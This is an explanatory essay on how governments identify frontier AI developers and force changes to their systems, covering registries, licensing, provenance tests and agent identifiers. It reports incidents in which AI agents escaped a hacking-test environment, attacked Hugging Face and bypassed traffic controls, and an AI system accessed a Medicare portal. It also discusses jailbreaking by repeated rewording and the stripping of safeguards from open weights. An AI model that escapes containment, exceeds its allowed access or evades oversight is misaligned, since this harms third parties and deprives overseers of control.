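# From identifying AI developers to enforcing constraints on their systems

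## The steps between naming a developer and changing its system

An AI developer is an organisation or person that trains an artificial intelligence model or substantially modifies one. Most of the strongest models come from a small group of companies with public names, registered offices and well-known chief executives. A regulator that wants one of these companies to remove a dangerous capability, or a customer that wants it to fix a fault, therefore starts out knowing which company to approach. How far they get towards changing the system depends on the law, on what the company needs from them, and on how the system is engineered.

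### How companies build and serve a frontier model

A modern AI system is built around a neural network, a program made of layers of small calculating units. The model's weights are the numbers that record how strong the connections between these units are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a team of over 100 independent experts, describes how an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes them by hand. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it.

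Developers start by collecting and cleaning text, images and other data, filtering out some harmful or duplicate material. In pre-training, they train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which they refine in post-training with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. At this stage they can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that acquiring the data, labour and computing to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

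A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These numbers are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that AI-specific thresholds were based mainly on training compute as of January 2025. Lawmakers can also use training cost. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of $100 million.

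A safeguard is a measure that limits what a model will do. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model's weights and classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block some of them. Developers now tend to layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that a single failure does less damage. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this "defence-in-depth".

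Where a safeguard sits affects who can change it. The deployer, which puts a model into use, may not be its developer. For example, a shop might run a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The shop's software sends each question to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. The shop can rewrite its instructions to the model, add a filter or change supplier, but it has no access to the weights, so it could not comply with an order to retrain the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and anyone with a copy can then retrain it or run it without the filters. The original developer can still be identified, but it no longer controls the copies.

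### Six steps

Suppose a government or court wants a developer to change a system. Six things have to hold:

1. Somebody knows who the developer is.
2. The government or court has jurisdiction over that developer.
3. It has legal authority to demand this particular change.
4. It has leverage.
5. The developer is technically able to make the change.
6. Somebody can check that the change happened.

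Knowing a developer's name does not give a state or court jurisdiction, which is legal power over a person or company. Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a lawsuit can begin only if the court has personal jurisdiction over the defendant, and that somebody has to serve the papers at an address. An American business supplies that address when it registers with a state. A court may be able to do very little about a developer with no office, staff or assets in its country, even if the developer is famous.

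A court can have full power over a company and still find no law that requires the company to change a model. SB 1047 contained a "kill switch" duty, which concerned the full shutdown of a model and its copies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared that bill with its successors in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this duty. They require a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks. A regulator relying only on those bills could demand this document but would have no basis for requiring a kill switch.

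Leverage is something the developer needs or values that another party can withhold, such as chips, a market or a contract. A party can have leverage without authority, or the reverse. A regulator whose largest fine is smaller than the developer's daily revenue has legal authority but little leverage. A large customer has no authority over the developer, but it can take its money elsewhere. Such a customer relies on its contract where a government would rely on jurisdiction and statute.

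Releasing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to change the system and for others to check the change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a developer cannot revise its design and training decisions after release, and that versions become hard to trace as they spread. The company can publish a corrected model, but nobody has to install it. Closed models are hard to check for a different reason. Hadfield notes that an outsider who tests a proprietary model through the developer's interface will struggle to tell whether the company has modified it since the test, or which model answered a given question.

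As a made-up example, suppose each of the six steps holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If identification were certain, five uncertain steps would remain, and the probability would rise to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

These figures are illustrative. Still, because the values for each step are multiplied together, improving a step that is already strong can raise the total only slightly, and identification of the big companies is already close to certain. Suppose instead that identification is certain, authority stands at 0.3 and the other four steps stand at 0.8. The total is about 0.12. Raising authority to 0.8 brings the total to 0.33, nearly three times as much.

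Independence is the weakest assumption here. A company with its headquarters, staff and data centres in one country is easy to name, sue and put under pressure for the same reason, so those steps will tend to succeed together. If all six steps always succeeded or failed together, the probability of all six succeeding would be 0.8. Making identification certain would not raise it, because the other five would still fail in the same cases. If the failures instead overlapped as little as possible, all six might never succeed together. So 0.26 is one point in a range from 0 to 0.8.

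### Seeing and acting

Scholars of government have long studied the gap between knowing about something and being able to change it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott uses "legibility" to mean the arrangement of people, land and goods in a form that officials can identify, count and monitor. He calls the premodern state "partially blind" because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, landholdings or even identity, and its interventions were often crude and self-defeating as a result. Permanent surnames and land registers gave officials some of this information. "Legibility is a condition of manipulation," Scott writes, and he argues that the deeper the intervention, the more information the state needs. A state can collect a few carts of grain without an accurate map, but it needs one to make its population healthy and literate.

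Under that rule, a developer's name and address allow only shallow interventions, such as serving a lawsuit or sending a tax bill. To order a company to change how it trains a model, a regulator needs to know much more, such as what data went in, what tests the staff ran and which safeguard failed. Hadfield applies Scott's term to frontier AI on the theory that "you can't regulate what you can't see". She argues that trade secrets and confidentiality agreements keep most of this knowledge inside private companies. Regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, but academic and public-sector researchers cannot reproduce the largest models in their own laboratories, partly because of the cost. She therefore proposes a national registry of frontier models, which would collect far more than names.

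Scott is also clear that legibility alone does not lead to intervention. In his account of the great disasters of state planning, legibility provides the capacity for large-scale intervention, an ideology provides the desire, and an authoritarian state provides the determination. He presents his cases, which include collective farms and forced villages, as warnings, so he is not arguing that states should make ever more of society legible. But in milder projects too, a state can have the capacity to intervene without the determination to do it.

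Christopher Hood (1983), in *Tools of Government*, distinguishes a government's detectors, which it uses to gather information, from its effectors, which it uses to act on the world. Writers on regulation often add a director between them, meaning a norm or standard against which officials judge what the detectors pick up. Identifying a developer and later checking whether it complied are both tasks for detectors. Jurisdiction, authority and leverage belong with the effectors, while technical ability belongs to neither because it is a fact about the developer. A government that spends all its effort on registers and reporting duties improves its detectors but may still be unable to change the systems it learns about.

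### Two starting positions

Some writers argue that frontier AI is unusually easy to govern because the few companies that build it are known and rich. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold would cover almost no one else. It also argues that advanced chips are scarce, and that a government could make access to them conditional on compliance. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that large companies are best able to bear the burden of regulation.

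In colonial Malaya, smallholders could undersell the big rubber estates, yet British officials kept favouring the estates. They did so partly to protect their countrymen's investments, but Scott thinks the main reason was that a few big businesses were much easier to monitor and tax than many small growers. On the optimistic view, frontier AI is already concentrated in a few big businesses, as rubber was on the estates.

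That holds only while the field stays concentrated, and the evidence on concentration is mixed. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, spreads capabilities cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that distillation and decentralised training have made many projects less dependent on large, centralised computing. Open-weight models tend to trail the proprietary frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A compute threshold is also a simplification of the kind Scott describes, because it replaces a complicated object with one number. Caputo warns of serious consequences for such rules if developers stop getting their gains from ever larger pre-training runs.

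One answer is to regulate developers as companies, without defining which models are covered. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers, regardless of the particular model or use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason: the frontier moves so fast that any definition of a frontier model soon becomes outdated, and the company is likely to outlast it. This seems a real improvement for regulating big companies, but it does little about capable developers that are small, abroad or anonymous.

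The sceptical position is that authority, will and reach are missing, rather than names. The six steps describe only what a party is able to do, not whether it has the will, so a government could satisfy all six and still not act. American politics in 2026 offers plenty of support for the sceptics. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. The companies were clearly identified, but the accord is voluntary, as the news agency AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In December AP still found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain, although a kill switch was back among the proposals, and it described a president who bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

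Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. ARI advocates for enforceable federal rules, but CSIS reached a compatible finding by comparing the texts: the most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that became law mirror what the industry already did.

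The federal executive's conduct does not fit neatly into either position. In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria, and in June the government had used an export control directive to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Such interventions are much easier when officials have only a handful of companies to deal with. But the companies were no better known in June than a year earlier, and the government intervened because the administration had become more willing to act. Stopping a release also does not correct the model, and a developer cannot know what changes would satisfy criteria the government has not stated.

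## How governments and victims find out who built a system

US officials already knew who had built the two Anthropic models when they cut off foreign access to them in June 2026. In other cases, a regulator may not know that a company has trained a model large enough for the law to cover, or an attack victim's only clue may be a network address in a server log.

### Developers who declare themselves

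The cheapest way for a government to get a name is to make the developer supply it. New York will do this under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. From 1 January 2027, under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no "large frontier developer" may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement has to contain:

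- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, meaning anyone with a stake of 5% or more in a privately held company (including people who held one in the past five years), or of 50% or more in a publicly traded one;
- a point of contact who receives questions from government, and two substitutes.

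The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts change materially. The statements go to a new state office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), which publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

New York opened its filing portal on 10 November, but developers do not have to file until 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives that date as the deadline, and the disclosure section takes effect the same day. Earlier press reports differed on when filing would start. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) said developers would register "come November". Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) gave November for compulsory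 registration in one place and 1 January for formal registration in another.

A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It also owes any unpaid share of DIGIT's running costs, which the large developers must cover between them. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, which is about 0.07% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the duty begins, and less than 0.004% of $10 billion. A company that wanted to stay off the list could treat this as a small fee. The statute allows other penalties as well, but Infobae reports that a state spokeswoman gave no details of how New York would act against companies that do not register.

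Most of the big companies will probably file anyway, since everyone knows where they are and they would gain little from contesting the requirement. DIGIT will have more trouble with developers nobody has noticed. It made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so for now it is unlikely to have the staff to search for them.

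The statement also links a company to its owners and contacts, but it does not link a system's behaviour to a company. The statute's list does not include the developer's models, the network addresses its systems use or the data centres it rents, although DIGIT can ask for more. A hospital under attack from an unknown AI system would therefore find nothing in the published list to match against its logs.

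The European Union's reporting duty applies to individual models. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires a provider (roughly what this reference calls a developer) to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching "high-impact capabilities", or of it becoming known that the model will reach them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the law presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of New York's threshold. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so they often know beforehand that a model will pass the threshold, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that notification may be due before training is complete. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before anyone can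 use it.

A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, but it has to prove this. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate the model as such on its own initiative. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

In late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal compliance talks. So the office had found those companies without their help. They were probably easy to find if they had products on the European market, but a company that trains a model and uses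 it only internally leaves much less for an outsider to see. For such cases, the office's new whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, may be more useful than any search.

China also runs a filing system for AI services, and Hadfield's proposed registry would be another source of names.

### What brings a developer under the law

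Self-declaration depends on developers recognizing that the law covers them. New York uses two thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A frontier developer is one that trains, or starts to train, a broadly usable model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both must report serious incidents, but only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement.

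The revenue test would leave a new laboratory with rich investors and no product off New York's list, even if a run of 10²⁶ operations made it a frontier developer. A chip of Nvidia's H100 type can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it runs at 40% of that in practice, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million, which investors could pay for a company with no revenue.

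The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have covered a company that spends heavily on training but has little revenue. It defined large developers by spending and set the threshold at $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers then switched to revenue. The final version, signed in March 2026, uses the same thresholds as California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Companies therefore don't have to work with two definitions, but revenue is a worse guide than spending to who is training large models.

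Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and drop the model from the definition. They think much of the danger lies in how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its weights and research secrets and how it uses unreleased models. A rule based on a single finished model is poorly suited to this conduct. They favour a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development, which start-ups would not reach. Bank supervisors similarly oversee the whole institution rather than approving each loan.

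An entity trigger may cover a large company that spends heavily on low-risk AI, such as AI for better advertising, and may miss a developer that splits its work among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. New York counts affiliates' revenue, which is one way to address such splitting.

The case for looking at the company gets stronger as training compute becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do. It is a poorer guide partly because it leaves out inference, the computing a finished model does each time it answers. Developers can often get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer on a problem, or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. New York's total counts the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) or material modification. It therefore includes training a model to reason in long chains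 of steps, but not the computing the model later uses to reason. Two models with the same training total can perform very differently if one user has a hundred times as much computing available for inference as the other.

Distillation is the other reason. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 10²⁴. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability, even though the rival used only a hundredth of the operations in New York's threshold. The December version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, but Mondaq's account of the final definitions contains no such test.

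The EU closes part of the gap. When the Commission decides whether a distilled version counts as a general-purpose model, its guidelines add in the compute used for the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This is simple enough when a company distils its own model, but a rival that distils someone else's may not know how much compute the original used, and so could not calculate the total accurately.

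Even a developer's own compute total can be disputed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that EU estimates include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. A lobbying statement in the German parliament's register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objects that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the part they keep. The objection comes from an interested party and may be overstated for a company with good records. But the company holds those records, so a regulator mostly has to accept the figure it gets.

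The European Commission's guidelines describe compute as an "imperfect proxy", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, and the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the 10²⁵ threshold as under review. A crude threshold may still be good enough for identifying developers. Making a harmless company fill in a registration form by mistake does less harm than leaving a dangerous one off the register, which is an argument for setting the registration threshold low and reserving the heavier duties for fewer companies.

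### Detection by cloud providers and model tests

Developers that do not own enough chips have to rent them, and the companies that rent them out know who pays. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) propose requiring cloud providers to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, as banks already must. The requirements would apply only to customers who buy enough computing to train a frontier model.

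In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment source, e-mail, telephone number and network addresses, and to identify the account's real owner. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on.

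A customer check works best on a big order. No cloud provider could overlook a customer who wanted 69 million chip-hours in three months. If the same customer spread the work evenly over a year and ten providers, each would see about 800 chips running continuously, which would stand out much less. Splitting a single run between distant data centres slows it down, though decentralised training methods are reducing the delay. The customer could also sign each contract through a different shell company, so the check has to identify the real owner. The check also misses some of the largest developers, who train in their own data centres and have no account for an outside provider to check. Their names are already public, but an outside count of their compute would still be useful.

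Sometimes an investigator can use a model but doesn't know who developed it. For example, a service may appear online under an unfamiliar name, and somebody may suspect that it runs on a modified copy of a known open-weight model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this that needs no access to the weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model and the possible parent, and records how often the two produce the same next word or word fragment. The tester then measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with the unrelated models, by more than chance would explain, the tester concludes that it derives from that parent.

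In a trial on more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90–95%, meaning that 5–10% of the models it flagged were not derived from the suspected parent. Its recall was 80–90%, so it missed 10–20% of the true descendants. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than frontier models have, so these rates may not hold for frontier models.

Precision also depends on how common true descendants are among the models tested. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 100 derive from a certain parent, with a test that catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would correctly flag 85 models and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of the regulator's accusations would be wrong. A positive result is much more reliable when investigators test a single service they already have reason to suspect.

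Investigators can do better if they have the weights of both models. Developers set a model's weights at random before training, so two models that began from separate random settings should show no match in the detailed arrangement of their internal units, however similar their abilities. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang, 2025) presents a test that looks for such a match and calculates how likely it would be by chance. The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models. This is an impressive result on a small sample, but investigators can't use the test if a company keeps its model's weights private.

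*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Jing Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gets around that by using the order of the training data. Models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model's memory follows the order in which a developer fed text to its own model, the suspect very probably descends from it. The researchers tested the method on more than 40 modified versions of two families of open models. In all but six cases, the odds of such a close match arising by chance were about one in 100 million or less. But the tester needs the original training order, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

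All three methods identify the parent model, whose developer is often already well known. If someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, a provenance test can show which company trained the original, but not who modified it. The tests that rely on inherited weights are also of little use when a rival distils a model into a new network that starts from its own random weights.

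### Tracing an incident to a system

After an attack, the victim usually begins with its own logs, which may contain a network address that belongs to a cloud provider. The provider knows which customer was using it at the time. If that customer is a deployer running somebody else's model, investigators need the developer's records to connect the activity to a particular model and account. Each of these companies can volunteer what it knows or wait for a court order, and any of them may have deleted its records.

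Identifying the developer took fewer steps after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, broke into it between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability and had escaped the environment meant to contain them.

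For at least four days after the disclosure, the public knew about the attack but not whose system was behind it, even though the developer is one of the best-known companies in the world. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own servers, but linking that damage to a test at OpenAI required OpenAI's records. Later investigators needed similar records to establish details that a victim's logs could not have supplied. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

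The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. OpenAI was already subject to the Act and officials knew how to reach it, but there was no reporting duty or channel that would have brought them the news sooner.

The Australian case took much longer. An AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September, when the developer reported it. Until then, officials could not have ordered a correction or asked for evidence, because they did not know about the access.

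In both cases the developer came forward, and it is hard to say how long identification would have taken otherwise. Cases where the developer never noticed, or noticed and kept quiet, do not appear in any public record, so the known incidents probably make attribution look easier than it is.

Incident-reporting laws are meant to make this less dependent on goodwill. From January, a frontier developer in New York must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three days would be a great improvement on three months, but a developer with poor monitoring may never learn enough to trigger the deadline, and the statute's definition of a critical safety incident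 may not cover every break-in. As National Law Review describes them, the duties also do not include telling the victim, so a foreign health ministry would depend on somebody in New York to pass the information on. A victim could send its own logs to DIGIT, which accepts reports of suspected incidents from the public and, according to Infobae, may forward them to other authorities.

### Identifiers for AI agents

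Some researchers want agents to carry identification from the start, so that victims do not have to wait for someone to admit responsibility. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt, Peter Wills and colleagues (2024), proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as the agent booking one customer's flight. Anyone who deals with the agent could use the identifier to look up relevant facts, such as who is responsible for it and whether similar systems have caused trouble before. An identifier for each instance is more useful than one for the whole model, because thousands of copies may be running at once and only one may have done the damage.

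A name typed into a message is easy to fake, so the identifier has to be verifiable, usually through a digital signature. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its servers sign each request with the secret key, and the receiving website checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests this way since 2025.

Such a signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but a website may also want to know whom the agent is acting for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South, Samuele Marro, Thomas Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) builds on the systems that let people log in to one website through an account at another. The agent carries a digital credential that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. If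 an agent with permission to read a calendar tries to empty a bank account, the bank can refuse and knows whom to contact.

These schemes work well for agents that follow the rules. But an agent that has broken out of a test can't be relied on to sign its requests, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model can leave the identifier out. Developers could make signing harder to avoid by sending all outgoing traffic through a gateway that adds the signature automatically. This works only if the agent has no other way to send traffic, and agents at OpenAI found another way in July.

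Websites could also refuse unsigned traffic. Today this would shut out nearly every human visitor, since ordinary browsers do not sign their requests either. A site might instead demand identification only for sensitive actions, such as changing a medical record. An identifier that follows an agent from site to site reduces privacy, because it also makes it possible to track the agent's user. One remedy is to give websites a meaningless code that only the developer can link to a person. A victim would then know within minutes which company to ask, but would still need that company or a court to open the records.

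## Registration and licensing as conditions of doing business

A doctor who is struck off the medical register can no longer legally practise, even though the authorities still know who she is, so whoever can remove her from the register has leverage over her. Several proposals for AI work the same way, as does one large system already operating in China. Licensing goes further than ordinary registration because the developer needs permission before it acts, and the authority can refuse.

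### How a register becomes an off-switch

Hadfield's registry, which she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023, starts with disclosure. A developer that wants to deploy one of its most advanced models in a country would tell a national registry how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, how many weights the model has, how it tested the model, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. It would face penalties for lying or leaving things out, but it would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Only the government would see this information, which it would keep confidential as a tax office does a company's accounts.

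Customers would do most of the enforcement, so the government would not need to inspect every sale. A business would face penalties if it bought a model, or a service based on one, without checking that the model had a valid registration. Employers already have a similar duty to check that a recruit may work in the country, and banks have one when a company opens an account.

Once buyers have to check that a model is registered, officials can stop its use by suspending the registration, which is why Hadfield calls the register an "off-switch". They might do so after one developer discloses a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet looked for in their own models. For a suspension to take effect quickly, buyers' software would have to check the register continually, perhaps every time it sends the model a request.

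Suppose officials suspend a model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' notes. The hospital's next check of the model's status fails, and its software stops sending notes. The developer loses payments from the hospital and every other law-abiding customer in the country, without a court having to reach its servers. But the hospital also loses its summaries without warning. An agency that expects this to happen in thousands of workplaces at once may hesitate to suspend a popular model except in an emergency. It would probably also need milder options, such as barring new customers or giving existing ones a month to switch.

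Under this design, a model stays on the market until an official finds a reason to stop it. Under licensing, the developer must give the authority a reason to allow the model before it goes on the market. The difference matters most for risks that nobody understands yet, because a registered model stays in use in the meantime, while an unlicensed one stays off the market. New York's disclosure statement is one of the weaker requirements, since customers have no duty to check the list.

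The off-switch works well against a foreign developer that sells to businesses. A government that cannot reach the developer can still fine the banks and hospitals that buy its systems. As Hadfield points out, this makes registration a practical requirement for market access. Her proposed duty to verify registration covers commercial buyers, though, so someone using a free foreign chatbot at home would not have to check. To close that gap, the law would have to put a duty on app stores and payment companies too. A developer that doesn't want customers in the country would still have no reason to register.

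Registration is harder to enforce when a developer uses a new model only for its own research. There is no buyer to check the register, and the developer may not have to register the model because it is not deploying it in the market. A register that relied on buyers could not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

A downloaded model's weights are stored on the user's own machines and keep working after a suspension. The law could still require businesses to stop using them, and most large companies would probably obey, but officials would have trouble finding those that didn't. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the register before using an open-weight model internally. She notes that such models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the frontier. That reason is weaker now that open-weight models are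 so close behind the proprietary frontier.

### China's filing system

Since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect, China has required some AI services to register with regulators, who can refuse them. A service offered to the public in mainland China needs a security assessment and a filing if it can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which regulators read broadly enough to include general-purpose chatbots. The Chinese term for the filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but a company cannot lawfully open such a service to the public until the filing is complete. Hadfield therefore describes the system as licensing.

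The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. It submits an application form, a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and pass it to the national office. Officials also question the model themselves. A company that only builds an app on a model someone else has filed can use a lighter local procedure.

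The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets numerical requirements for the tests:

- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable.
- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them.
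- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Testers draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

Because the standard requires models to answer some questions, developers cannot simply train a model to refuse everything remotely political. The standard also requires a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and manual checks on samples of the training data.

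By the end of 2024 the CAC had counted 302 filed services, 238 of them added that year. The total passed 600 in 2025. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the authorities took action against more than 3,500 AI products within about two months. That figure includes both unfiled services and products that broke other rules, such as "undressing" apps, so the number removed only for lack of filing is unknown. Private companies also control access to the market. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store in the weeks before the rules took effect, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits.

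The Chinese rules handle the three difficult cases much as Hadfield's registry would. The CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Companies that use generative AI internally, without offering it to the public, are exempt. And a filing does not restrict what people abroad do with weights they have downloaded. After DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer politically sensitive questions and released the result within weeks.

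China's experience is good evidence that a government can compel hundreds of developers to change their models' outputs. Companies build blocklists, filter training data and train refusals because they cannot lawfully offer their models to the Chinese public without a filing. Older censorship laws partly explain this behavior, since they would have pushed Chinese companies in the same direction anyway. But those laws did not set a 95% refusal rate, and it is unlikely that so many companies would have chosen that number independently.

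It is much weaker evidence about safety. The 31 risks are mostly about content: threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of business ethics, and violations of privacy. There is no separate category for a model's ability to help design a pathogen or evade its operators. Officials can also compare a model's answers about the Tiananmen Square protests with the answers they want, but nobody has a similar standard for determining whether an agent will break out of a test after three days of work.

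The pass rates would also be too low for severe dangers. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden requests answers one in 20. If each rewording of a request independently had a 5% chance of getting through, a user would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. That may be tolerable for political insults, but it plainly isn't for instructions on making a nerve agent.

### Designs for a licence

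Western researchers were discussing licences before China's rules took effect. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting, and a way to make developers comply. To enforce compliance, they considered giving a supervisory authority power to identify and punish violations, or licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but their employers did not endorse it.

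Under their scheme, a risk assessment might lead to unrestricted release, release with extra safeguards or no release. They also thought frontier developers should eventually assess risks before training and avoid large jumps in ability between generations, but called such practices "nascent". Both ideas reappeared in proposals three years later.

Medicine is the usual model for approval before release. An American company tests a new drug on progressively larger groups of people, usually in three phases, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may not sell the drug until the agency accepts that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If the FDA refuses, it lists what is missing and the company can try again. Hadfield argues that this works because drug developers can draw on established science about which risks to look for and how to run and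 analyse a trial.

This is harder to apply to AI than to drugs because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may alter a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools, and customers will put it to uses nobody tested. An AI licence would have to state which changes need fresh approval. If every change needed it, developers would delay security fixes as well as risky upgrades, but exempting minor changes would tempt them to describe major ones as minor.

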